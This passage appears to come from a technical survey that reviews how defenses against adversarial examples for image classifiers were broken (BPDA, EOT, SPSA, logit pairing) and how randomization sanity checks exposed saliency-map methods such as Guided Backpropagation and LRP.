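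Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training kept 30% accuracy in the same study at twice that budget, but it counts as broken because Buckman and coauthors had claimed about 80%. Cascade training kept 15% and counts as unbroken. The count is therefore a good measure of how often designers overestimated their defenses, but a poor way to rank the defenses by robustness.

### The LID detector and image quilting

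Ma and colleagues had found that LID, the nearest-neighbor score with the useless gradient, tends to be larger for adversarial examples, so a simple classifier could use it to detect them. They told Athalye and colleagues that they did not intend this detector as a defense. But their own attacks on it had all failed, and they had cited this as evidence that it was hard to evade.

The attack that defeated the detector needed neither BPDA nor EOT. In an early version of the study, Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and generated examples that the network misclassified with high confidence. At a perturbation budget of 0.015, these cut the network's accuracy to 2%. The detector accepted 97% of them as ordinary images, almost the same rate as for unaltered images (98%). The result is informative about the detector, but a count of only proposed defenses would exclude it, leaving six failures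 out of eight, five of them complete.

Image quilting, one of five transformations in the paper by Guo and colleagues, rebuilds an image from small patches of clean images. Guo and colleagues had not succeeded in attacking their own defenses in the white-box setting, which they attributed to the attacker's lack of access to the random choices made at test time. Athalye and colleagues did not have that access either, but by combining EOT with BPDA they made the classifier give their chosen wrong label on every image. After discussions with Guo and colleagues, Athalye and colleagues added a note that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who lacks complete information about the quilting process. Neither paper tested this claim, which assumes a different threat model.

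### How the claim changed between versions

In the first version, dated 1 February 2018, Athalye and colleagues wrote that their case study covered "all defenses" accepted at ICLR. They reported that seven of eight relied on obfuscated gradients and that they had circumvented all seven. In a revision, they limited this description to non-certified defenses that claim white-box security, and reported that they had circumvented six completely and one partially. They later added cascade adversarial training, which raised the total to nine and lowered the share of failures from 88% to 78%. In the final abstract, they also specified that the attacks succeed in the threat model each paper considers.

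The number of complete breaks changed from seven to six because of Defense-GAN. The first version counted the search over the generator's inputs as a complete break, but that search defeats only an ideal cleaning loop. BPDA succeeded on only 45% of images against the real loop.

Other revisions also favored the defenses. The reported accuracy of thermometer encoding with adversarial training rose from 20% to 30%. Athalye and colleagues dropped a statement that every gradient-masking defense they knew of showed at least one of their warning signs.

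At the ICML talk they named Defense-GAN as a challenge for others. Jalal and colleagues solved it in a revision of their paper dated July 2019. They searched for an input z to the generator G that maximizes

E[ L( C(G(z) + σ · τ/‖τ‖), y ) ],

where C is the classifier, y is the correct label, τ is random noise and σ sets its size. L is the highest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the correct one. They kept G(z) within the same distance of the original image that Athalye and colleagues had used. Averaging over the noise favors images that still fool the classifier after a small shift, which is probably why they survive the imprecise loop. Accuracy fell to 3%. Jalal and colleagues also noticed that the 2018 test had used somewhat different settings from the original Defense-GAN paper, and with the original settings accuracy fell to 5%. Caution about Defense-GAN was right on the evidence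 available in 2018, but the defense was no more robust than the other six.

### Objections from defenders

The objection that this is "just gradient masking" is about whether the idea was new. It does not affect the count, because the robustness claims failed whatever the cause is called.

A more serious objection is that some defenses have several parts, and Athalye and colleagues broke each part separately. They admitted this but replied that several weak defenses usually don't make a strong one without some argument that they cover each other's weaknesses, citing work by He and colleagues on such combinations. Their reply makes it unlikely that the combined defenses were robust, but it is weaker evidence than an attack on the combination.

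They also answered "Not usually" when asked whether they had tested the defenses together with adversarial training, which four of the nine papers had proposed. The final paper gives results for two of these combinations: thermometer encoding made adversarial training worse, and PixelDefend did not improve it. For the other two, input transformations and random resizing, the 0% figure applies only to the defense on its own.

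Some designers had argued that nobody could run the attack that would break their defense. Xie and colleagues proposed random resizing and padding, which enlarges each image from 299 pixels across to a random size of up to 330 and places it at random in a frame of 331, giving 12,528 possible patterns. Their strongest attack optimized against 21 fixed patterns, and they called an attack on many more "computationally impossible". EOT needs only a few random patterns at each step, and it cut accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even under the stricter ten-out-of-ten count.

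The slides also include the question "Did we get it right?" Athalye and colleagues answered that they had first reproduced each defense's original claim against the weaker attack used to support it, and had shown their results to the defenses' designers. They added that they might still be wrong, and pointed to their public code.

### The error in the pruning attack

The 2018 study made a mistake with one of the seven. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) reported in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that the study had attacked a weakened copy of the pruning defense. Dhillon was the first author of the pruning paper. Carlini had written the faulty copy and took sole responsibility for it.

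In each layer, the defense draws neurons at random, r times with replacement, and sets every neuron it never draws to zero. The chance of drawing neuron j on a given draw is its share of the layer's total activation, pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σₖ|hₖ|. Its chance of surviving all r draws is

qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ,

and the defense divides each surviving value by qⱼ to keep the average unchanged. Dhillon and coauthors had recommended setting r equal to m, the number of neurons in the layer. They had also averaged the network's output over many random passes, which offsets the accuracy lost to pruning.

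Carlini's copy left out the averaging, so it needed r = 2m to reach the reported accuracy of about 83% on unaltered images. With that setting, a neuron with average activation in a wide layer survives pruning about 86% of the time, compared with about 63% when r = m. The copy therefore pruned far less than the real defense, which made the network more predictable for the attacker.

When Dhillon and Carlini restored the original setting and averaged over 100 passes, the 2018 attack no longer worked. Even after more than 10,000 steps, it produced the target label on fewer than half of the images, and accuracy stayed at the level reported in the pruning paper. They then looked for signs of gradient masking and found that adversarial examples made on the same network without pruning succeeded 70% of the time, more often than the direct attack. They therefore took gradients from the unpruned network,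 using a form of BPDA that keeps the pruning on the forward pass and removes it on the backward pass. Accuracy fell to 0.1% at a budget of 0.031.

The pruning defense still belongs among the six complete breaks, but the published evidence for this was wrong from 2018 to 2020. Carlini had matched the defense's original accuracy using the wrong setting, so the match did not reveal the error. Dhillon and Carlini write that the need for a different setting should have been a warning, and that they found the mistake only because both teams had released their code. They also caution that BPDA often makes attacks worse unless the attacker applies it carefully.

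### Other tests from 2018

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues at DeepMind reached similar conclusions with a different approach in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). They were finishing the paper when the obfuscated gradients preprint appeared. They define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as its true worst-case loss within the budget minus the loss the attack finds. A model with high obscurity has many adversarial examples that the attack misses.

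To expose such models, they used a gradient-free method called SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation). It picks a random direction v, in which every pixel moves either up or down by the same amount δ, and compares the model's loss f on both sides of the image:

g = v · (f(x + δv) − f(x − δv)) / 2δ

It averages many such estimates and updates the image. If δ is large enough, the method can find a slope even where the gradient is zero. In the earlier rounding example, the pixel is at 0.52 and the gradient is zero. With δ = 0.04, the two test points are 0.56 and 0.48, which round to 0.6 and 0.5 and give scores of +0.5 and −0.5. The estimated slope is 12.5, so the attack raises the pixel. The test points can lie outside the budget, because only the final image has to stay within it.

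Uesato and colleagues picked four defenses that they expected to be obscure and one that they did not. They used SPSA where ordinary gradients were unavailable or useless:

- PixelDefend fell from 75% accuracy to 10% on CIFAR-10, close to the 9% that Athalye and colleagues had found with BPDA. Neither team attacked an exact copy of the original, since both changed how the image model was implemented.
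- JPEG compression, one of the simpler transformations in Guo and colleagues' paper, fell from 15% to 0% on ImageNet.

A gradient-based attack was enough to break the other two suspect defenses. Random resizing and padding fell from 36% to 1% when Uesato and colleagues averaged over the random choices, using a quarter of the budget that Athalye and colleagues had used. A denoising network by Liao and colleagues fell from 75% to 0%. Because it was fully differentiable, Uesato and colleagues could treat the denoiser and the classifier as one network and run PGD on it. Its designers had tested it with images made to fool the classifier without the denoiser. The denoiser had won a defense competition at the NIPS conference against more than 100 black-box attackers, and random resizing had come second, but those results were not evidence of white-box robustness.

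The fifth defense was Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. It kept 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. This agreement matters for the fairness of the count because a second team, using another method, confirmed two of the complete breaks and failed to break the defense that had survived the first study.

The problem also affected defenses without rounding steps, random choices or long loops. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed training a network to give similar logits to an image and an adversarial version of it. They claimed state-of-the-art accuracy against both white-box and black-box attacks. Goodfellow had also coauthored the papers on FGSM and thermometer encoding, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation for the defense's later failure.

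Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the released ImageNet models at a perturbation budget of 16/255. They reduced accuracy under targeted attack from the claimed 27.9% to 0.6%, and the network gave the wrong label they had chosen 98.6% of the time. When any wrong label counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%. This test is less independent than the one at DeepMind because Athalye also worked on the original count.

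They needed only ordinary PGD, run for more steps. The released evaluation code ran it for 20 steps, and raising this to 100 already reduced accuracy considerably. They used up to 1,000 steps for their final results. Their plots of the loss around test images suggest why 20 steps were too few. Logit pairing sometimes made the loss lower and bumpier close to the image, so PGD needed more steps to reach an adversarial example that still existed.

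Kannan and coauthors acknowledged the result but replied that the figures in their paper came from different models, which they had not released and were still investigating. The attack therefore showed that the released models were not robust, but it did not directly test the models behind the 27.9%.

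## How did random networks show that some saliency maps ignore the model?

A saliency map that shows what a network has learned should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by drawing a map for a trained network, replacing its weights with random ones, drawing the map again for the same image and measuring how similar the two maps were. The test does not require a correct map for comparison. A map that stays the same cannot help anyone debug the network, because it would have looked the same if the network had learned nothing.

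The plain gradient and GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, which produce some of the cleanest pictures, failed. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients had mixed results, because their maps still looked right while the signs of the values became random.

### The methods

Each method takes an image x and the score S(x) of one class, usually its logit, and returns one number per pixel. The gradient is the original saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues:

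E(x) = ∂S/∂x

A pixel's gradient can differ from its contribution to the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, the usual nonlinear function in image networks, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero and gives x no credit for the rise.

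Gradient times input multiplies the two pixel by pixel, an operation written ⊙:

E(x) = x ⊙ ∂S/∂x

People who work with linear models routinely do the same, since a weight times a value is what that value adds to the score. Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient on the straight path from the baseline x̄ to x by the distance between them:

E(x) = (x − x̄) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

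In the ReLU example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x full credit for the rise of 1. In general, the contributions of all pixels add up to S(x) − S(x̄), a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

With random noise gᵢ in the i-th of N copies of the image, SmoothGrad's average is:

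E_SG(x) = (1/N) · Σᵢ E(x + gᵢ)

The other three methods were made for convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small filters, such as 3 × 3 grids of weights, across the image and records how strongly each position matches each filter. The record for one filter is called a feature map.

Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation lets a gradient R through a ReLU only if the unit was active, that is, if its output f was positive. Guided Backpropagation also requires the gradient itself to be positive:

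R_below = R if f > 0 and R > 0, else 0

The result is no longer the derivative of the score. GradCAM leaves the backward pass alone but stops it at the last convolutional layer. It gives each feature map Aᵏ of that layer a weight, the average gradient over its Z positions, and adds up the weighted maps:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ,  E(x) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖAᵏ )

This produces a coarse map, because the last convolutional layer has far fewer positions than the image has pixels. Guided GradCAM multiplies the coarse map by the Guided Backpropagation map to add fine detail.

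### Randomizing the weights

Adebayo and colleagues randomized weights in two ways. In cascading randomization, they randomized the layers one after another, starting nearest the output, until no trained weights were left. They did this block by block, in 17 stages, for Inception v3, a large network that classifies ImageNet photographs. In independent randomization, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in all the others, to see which layers a map depends on. They repeated both tests on two smaller kinds of network, one convolutional and one fully connected, trained on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a similar collection of small gray images of clothing. The results did not depend on whether the new weights were drawn from a normal or a uniform distribution.

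They compared maps mainly with Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks each map's pixels by importance and compares the two rankings. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. They computed it once with signs, so that evidence for a class ranks above evidence against it, and once on absolute values, so that strong evidence of either kind ranks high. For the photographs they added two measures of visual similarity. SSIM (the structural similarity index) compares small windows of the two maps, and the other measure compares the directions of their edges. As a check, they compared gradient maps with pure noise, and all four scores were within 0.002 of zero. Two maps of the same photograph, however, may score higher than that just because they share the photograph.

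| Method | As the weights became random |
|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changed substantially |
| GradCAM | The map changed, although SSIM stayed high |
| SmoothGrad | The map changed, but edges stayed visible |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | The outline stayed visible, but the signs became random |
| Guided Backpropagation, Guided GradCAM | The map hardly changed |

For methods in the middle of the table, the result depends on the measure. In the main example, a photograph of a junco (a small bird), Integrated Gradients and gradient times input still showed a recognizable outline of the bird after several blocks of Inception v3 had been given random weights. The maps also stayed similar by the visual measures and the absolute-value correlation. The signed correlation, however, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Its curve was the same for these two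 methods and the plain gradient, so anyone who uses the signs could say that all three pass. But people often look at maps of absolute values, and in those only the plain gradient clearly changed.

GradCAM's pass has a similar qualification. Its SSIM scores were close to those of the two methods that failed, probably because its maps are so coarse that small windows of any two look alike. Readers also differ about whether SmoothGrad passed. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts it as passing but notes that its map turns into a noisy edge detector when one would expect complete noise. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) counts only two methods as fully passing.

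Adebayo and colleagues reported that Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps did not change on any network or dataset, however much of the network was random. One example used a network trained to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray. Its Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a network with entirely random weights.

Part of this result came from a programming error. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, got different Guided Backpropagation maps when they repeated the cascade. They confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the maps of both failing methods identical once the randomization reached the early layers. With their own code, the map still didn't change when they randomized the last layer, which turns features into class scores. Guided Backpropagation therefore still fails, but its maps do depend on some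 of the weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, still cites it as the example of a sanity-check failure. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) dispute how much the tests prove about any method.

### Randomizing the labels

In their second test, Adebayo and colleagues kept the training procedure the same but shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7. A network can only memorize such a training set, because the labels no longer have any relationship to the images. They trained the network until it classified more than 95% of the training images correctly, but it still did no better than guessing on new ones. Then they compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They ran this test only on the small networks, so it covers fewer cases than the weight test.

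For example, if someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random, trained a network on them, and got the same saliency maps as from a network trained on the real diagnoses, the maps could not have shown anything about how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the GradCAM maps broke up into more disconnected pieces. Guided Backpropagation also changed visibly, so it failed less completely than in the first test. But its map for a handwritten 0 still gave positive importance to most of the digit, which would look plausible to anyone unaware that the network had learned nonsense. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients again mixed up the signs but kept the shape of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that an analyst who judged the maps by eye could mistake them for legitimate explanations.

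### How the input shows through

A linear model of a two-pixel image reproduces the split result. The image is x = (3, 0), with one bright pixel and one black one. The trained weights are (2, −1), and the random weights that replace them are (−1, 3).

| | Trained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, −1) | (−1, 3) |
| Gradient times input | (6, 0) | (−3, 0) |
| Gradient times input, absolute and scaled to 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

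The gradient ranks the first pixel higher for the trained model and the second pixel higher for the random one, with or without signs. Gradient times input gives the second pixel zero for both models because that pixel is black, even though the random model has its largest weight there. Taking absolute values and scaling the result for display makes the two maps identical. With the signs kept, the first pixel moves from the top of the ranking to the bottom. In a larger image, a random weight has the same sign as the trained weight about half of the time, so agreements and reversals cancel and the signed correlation is near zero, as it was for Inception v3.

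Integrated Gradients gives the same numbers here. The gradient of a linear model is w everywhere, so its average along the path is also w, and the map is (x − x̄) ⊙ w. With a black baseline this is (6, 0). Adebayo and colleagues include an extra factor of one half in the formula, which would give (3, 0). This must be a mistake, because completeness requires the map to sum to the score difference, which is 6. The factor disappears when the map is scaled, so it does not affect their argument.

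They also checked the effect on ImageNet photographs without a network. For a fixed image x, they replaced the gradients with two unrelated random vectors, u and v, and compared x ⊙ u with x ⊙ v. The products stayed similar even when the random vectors differed drastically. The effect is strongest for images such as MNIST digits, whose background is exactly zero, because every product then has the outline of the digit. It also applies to some methods outside the table. For ReLU networks without bias terms, some versions of DeepLIFT and of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) give the same result as gradient times input. Both methods pass importance scores backwards from layer to layer.

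### How a random network finds edges

Guided Backpropagation does not multiply by the input, so something else must make its maps resemble the image. In the workshop version of their study, Adebayo and colleagues suspected the network's architecture, because convolutional networks capture low-level structure before any training. In one experiment they cite, a classifier trained on the features of a random three-layer network misread only 2% of MNIST digits. They reasoned that if an explanation mostly reflects the lower layers, it will look sensible whether or not the network has been trained.

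The later version supports this with a derivation for the smallest possible case. The network slides one 3 × 3 filter w over a gray image, applies ReLU at every position and adds up the results:

S(x) = Σᵢⱼ ReLU( (w ∗ x)ᵢⱼ )

Let aᵢⱼ be 1 where the ReLU is on and 0 where it is off. Then the gradient at a pixel away from the border is

∂S/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ · wₖₗ, with k and l running from −1 to 1.

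The gradient depends only on which of the nine units around the pixel are on; the pixel's brightness does not appear in the formula. In an evenly colored area, all nine units are in the same state, so every pixel there gets the same value. Near an edge, some are on and some are off, so the value changes.

A single row of pixels shows how a random filter's gradients can mark an edge. Suppose the brightness drops from 5 to 1 partway along the row, and the filter multiplies each pixel by −1, its left neighbor by −1 and its right neighbor by 3. Away from the drop, the filter's output is 5 on the bright side and 1 on the dark side, so every unit there is on and every gradient is −1 − 1 + 3 = 1. At the drop, two units get −7 and −3 and switch off. This changes the gradients of the four nearest pixels to 2, 3, −1 and −2, while the rest stay at 1. Other random filters would give different numbers,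 and some would miss this edge, but none would pick out a spot inside an area of uniform brightness.

Saliency maps from larger networks show the same pattern. Of the methods tested, Guided Backpropagation and its variants produced the maps that most resembled the output of an edge detector, and they were also the least sensitive to randomization. When Adebayo and colleagues blacked out everything in an image except its edges, the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM looked much the same as before. They warn of confirmation bias. People expect a classifier to focus on an object's outline, so they can easily mistake a drawing of the outline for an explanation.

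The derivation cannot explain why the gradient passed the test and Guided Backpropagation failed, because the two methods are identical in this network. Every ReLU feeds into a plain sum, so the gradient from above is always +1 and Guided Backpropagation has no negative gradients to remove. Adebayo and colleagues say only that a similar principle may hold for stacked layers. Seeing where the two methods differ requires a network in which some of the gradients from above are negative.

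### Why Guided Backpropagation returns the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, had already analyzed such a network, and they presented the result at the same conference as the obfuscated gradients paper. Their network has one convolutional layer with N random filters wᵢ, a ReLU, and a final layer of random weights V that turns the filter outputs into class scores. The filters look at small overlapping patches yⱼ of the image. For each patch, the saliency map contains the sum

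Σᵢ h(Vᵢⱼ) · wᵢ, taken over the filters with wᵢ · yⱼ > 0.

For the plain gradient, h leaves V unchanged. For Guided Backpropagation, h sets negative values of V to zero.

The condition wᵢ · yⱼ > 0 keeps only the filters that point roughly the same way as the patch. For a patch (1, 0) and the four filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), only the first two respond, and their average is (1, 0), the patch itself. The same happens with many random filters in any number of dimensions, because the parts perpendicular to the patch cancel and the patch's direction remains.

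Guided Backpropagation multiplies these filters by weights that are never negative, so their average is not zero. Together, the patches form the image, and by the theorem, the map approaches x as N grows. This limit does not depend on the class or the particular random weights. The plain gradient multiplies the same filters by weights that are negative as often as positive, so their average is zero, and Nie and colleagues prove that what is left behaves like random noise.

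The number of filters needed to recover the image depends mainly on filter size. For filters of 3 × 3 pixels and three colors, about a thousand are enough to keep the error below 0.1. Each unit in a fully connected network has to match the whole image instead of a small patch, so recovery should be far harder. Nie and colleagues confirmed this with a photograph of a tabby cat. Guided Backpropagation produced a recognizable cat from a random convolutional network with 256 filters, but only noise from a fully connected one with 4,096 units. Even with 70,000 units and a reduced image, the fully connected network did not recover the image as well as a convolutional network with 64 filters.

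The argument is less strict for trained networks, because their weights are not random. The first filters of a trained network mostly respond to edges, so a patch without an edge activates few of them and drops out of the map. Higher layers remove more patches in the same way. The result is a partial copy of the image that keeps the object's edges and loses much of the background, which is what people had admired in these maps. In VGG-16, an older ImageNet network, Nie and colleagues found that the units after the convolutional layers had very similar distributions of weights. Each unit therefore sends back nearly the same picture, so the map hardly changes with the class it is meant to explain.

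Their experiments support this in several ways:

- Over 10,000 ImageNet images, gradient maps for two randomly chosen classes differed much more than Guided Backpropagation maps did, both in a trained VGG-16 and in a random one.
- They used FGSM to change a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 called it a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same although the network's answer was different.
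- With trained convolutional layers and random weights in all the layers after them, Guided Backpropagation drew almost the same map as for the fully trained network.
- Randomizing only the first convolutional layer made the map blurry. Randomizing a late one left it clean.

The last result fits the bug that Sixt and colleagues found. Guided Backpropagation depends on training, mainly that of the early filters, which determine which parts of the image can pass through. It depends very little on the layers that distinguish a cat from a dog.

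### Why other modified methods lose the later layers

Sixt and colleagues found the same weakness in a larger family of methods that rewrite the backward pass. One of these, a version of LRP, divides the importance of each neuron among its inputs in proportion to what each input contributed, but counts only positive contributions:

rᵢ = Σⱼ ( [wⱼᵢhᵢ]⁺ / Σₖ[wⱼₖhₖ]⁺ ) · rⱼ

Here rⱼ is the importance of neuron j in the upper layer, hᵢ is the output of neuron i below it, wⱼᵢ is the weight between them, and [ ]⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero. Two other methods, Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation, use the same rule.

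Each layer thus multiplies the importance scores by a matrix without negative entries. Such a matrix can only blend scores, so the differences between them shrink. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes two thirds of its importance to the one directly below and one third to the other. The scores start at (1, 0) for the class "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". After one layer they are (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67). After five layers they are (0.502, 0.498) and (0.498, 0.502), so the two explanations are practically the same.

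Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one. Such a matrix maps every vector to a multiple of the same vector c, so only the length and sign of the result can vary. Saliency maps are rescaled for display, which removes the length. In the extreme case, the last layer of the network, which makes the decision, can at most flip the sign of the map. The true gradient doesn't have this problem because its matrices have negative entries, which can push two vectors apart again.

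They tested eight kinds of modified backpropagation on VGG-16, on the deeper ResNet-50 and on a small network, using 200 images for each. They replaced the importance scores at an upper layer with random vectors, passed these down through the network and measured the angle between the results. For nearly all the methods, the cosine of that angle rose to at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. For one image, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. When they explained a random class instead of the correct one, the methods whose results had converged had structural similarity (SSIM) scores very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

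DeepLIFT was the exception. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but lets each kind turn into the other as it passes them back through the network. When Sixt and colleagues switched this exchange off, DeepLIFT converged like the rest. This is better evidence for their explanation than the theorem alone, because they changed only the step that, according to the theory, prevents convergence.

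The matrix argument does not cover Guided Backpropagation, because its extra ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear and a product of fixed matrices can't describe it. For this method, Sixt and colleagues rely on the analysis by Nie and colleagues. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer a single explanation for Guided Backpropagation and the methods the matrix argument covers. According to their theory, all of these methods discard terms that point away from the activations in the layer below, which brings the map closer to the input at every layer, even when the weights are random. Their proof also assumes less than the earlier one, since the random filters must be spread evenly over all directions but need not be Gaussian. In VGG-16, filters drawn from a ring reproduced the input about as well as Gaussian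 ones, as they predicted, and filters drawn from a square did clearly worse.

Zheng and colleagues also tried to distinguish their theory from the rank-one account. If later layers had no influence on the map, deleting most of their weights should leave it unchanged, just as randomizing them does. They kept only 0.25% of the input neurons in a fully connected layer and one row and column of each convolutional filter, and the maps lost much of their content. This is evidence against any claim that the maps ignore every change to the upper layers. It is weaker evidence against the theorem, because the theorem excludes matrices with empty columns, and deleting nearly all the weights could easily produce those.

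Sixt and colleagues also asked why so few people had noticed the fault. There is no correct map to compare against, so people can easily blame the network for a strange explanation. The usual test images also show only one object each, so nobody sees that the map for "dog" would have highlighted a cat if one were present. The fault may not matter much in some uses. Böhle and colleagues had used the positive-only version of LRP to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Sixt and colleagues accept that local, low-level features may be enough there, because the disease affects the whole brain and the scans contain no competing object.

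## What does failing or passing the randomization test prove?

Failing the test proves only that a method's map for an image can't show what training did to the network, because a random network gives the same map. Later objections don't weaken this 2018 conclusion, but they do weaken two broader ones, that some methods are completely independent of the model and that methods whose maps change more are better. Passing proves even less, since the plain gradient passed but did no better than random choice in another benchmark at finding the pixels that carry the information a network needs.

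### Absolute values and black pixels

In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly defended Integrated Gradients against the workshop version of the test. They traced the method's apparent failure on MNIST to two choices by Adebayo and colleagues, who had dropped the signs of the scores and compared all pixels, including the black ones. Black pixels get a score of zero whatever the weights, and they make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image, so any two maps of the same digit agree on most pixels.

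Spearman's correlation counts this agreement as similarity. If a share k of the pixels is zero in both maps, and the remaining scores are positive and unrelated, the correlation is roughly

ρ ≈ 3k / (3k + (1 − k)²)

For k = 0.5 this gives 0.86, in line with the value above 0.8 that Sundararajan and Taly measured on random vectors. For k = 0.8 it gives 0.98. Two maps with nothing in common except a black background would therefore look almost identical by this measure.

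When they left out the black pixels, the average correlation over 50 digits dropped to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomized, and it stayed there. Multiplying one digit by two unrelated random vectors gives products that correlate at 0.424, so the remaining similarity came from the brightness of the strokes. When the scores kept their signs, the correlation fell to zero. In pictures that showed positive and negative scores separately, parts of an 8 changed sign.

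The two sides hardly disagree about the measurements. Sundararajan and Taly claimed only that the experiment had not shown Integrated Gradients to be untrustworthy, and they agreed that people look at the pictures, not the numbers. Adebayo and colleagues added the signed correlation in their later version. They acknowledged that rescaling a map for display hides that its values add up to a difference in the model's score, but argued that this does not affect how people perceive the picture.

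In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary Integrated Gradients with a version that leaves out the multiplier (x − x̄) and keeps only the averaged gradient. On an Inception image classifier, the maps without the multiplier looked random from the third randomized layer onward, and their SSIM scores were almost half those of the ordinary maps. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend checking any such map by drawing it with and without the multiplier. Without it, however, the attribution scores no longer add up to the difference in the network's output.

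They also ran the test on BERT, a language model, after training it to tell positive from negative sentences. In this test, both versions became dissimilar to the original explanation, with a median similarity near zero. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, each with its own score, and a user adds these scores to get one score per word. Positive and negative terms tend to cancel in the sum, which removes most of the multiplier's effect. The averages come from only ten examples, and the team measured similarity differently for images and text, so the two effect sizes are hard to compare. Still, a failure on photographs clearly does not always carry over to text.

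### When the object is all there is to highlight

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that similar maps from a trained and a random network do not necessarily count against a saliency method. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A trained network should rely on that digit, and a random network might respond to it too if it represents its input at all well, so both maps could be correct. Yona and Greenfeld extended the objection to ImageNet, where most photographs show one centered object.

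They proposed averaging the effect of training over several tasks t:

Λ(x) = Σₜ ( S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′) ) · Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here S(x; Mₜ) is the map for image x from a network trained on task t, and S(x; M′) is the map from a random network. Yona and Greenfeld present the formula as a correction for confounding, because the task determines both the trained network and the images. This is slightly inaccurate, because the test holds the image fixed, which already blocks the path in their causal diagram by which the task could distort the comparison. They are still right that the 2018 experiments on standard datasets measured only one term of the sum, and that other terms may be large.

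To show this they designed tasks on which the correct map should differ from a picture of the whole image:

- They deleted the bottom half of half the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell damaged digits from whole ones. For a whole digit, the Guided Backpropagation map from this network clearly differed from that of a random one.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, each with 99% accuracy. On the same image, the first network's map marked the shape and the second's marked the digit.
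- They joined small photographs from two groups of classes, for example an espresso and a baboon, and used only the first group as labels. After further training on these pairs, a network reached about 77% accuracy, and its map marked the espresso alone. Maps from the same network before this training, and from a random one, marked both pictures.

The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed equally well. Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye from examples, which is a weak method in a dispute about visual judgment, but the differences they describe are large enough to refute the general claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. Chaszczewicz also reads a failure more narrowly, as showing that the network's structure is strong enough to produce a plausible map for one combination of method and task.

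This does not help someone debugging a network on ordinary photographs, where the original objection to unchanged maps still applies.

Some of these doubts date from 2018, when a reviewer questioned the test with shuffled labels in the comments NeurIPS published on the paper by Adebayo and colleagues. The reviewer suggested that the features that help a network recognize an image may be the same ones that help it memorize the image, in which case similar maps would not indicate a flaw. The reviewer also pointed out that a network with a single convolutional layer is a kind of edge detector, so a map full of edges may describe it accurately. After the reply, the reviewer raised the paper's score to 8 but still thought it lacked a thorough discussion of the label test.

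A second reviewer noticed that the Guided GradCAM maps looked pixel-for-pixel identical to the Guided Backpropagation maps beside them. The Guided GradCAM maps should have been blank wherever GradCAM gave a weight of zero. The reviewer also asked whether Guided Backpropagation was implemented correctly. A year later, Sixt and colleagues confirmed a bug that affected both methods.

### What top-down randomization leaves intact

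The same reviewer asked what would happen if the randomization started at the input instead of the output. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) argues that the direction matters a great deal.

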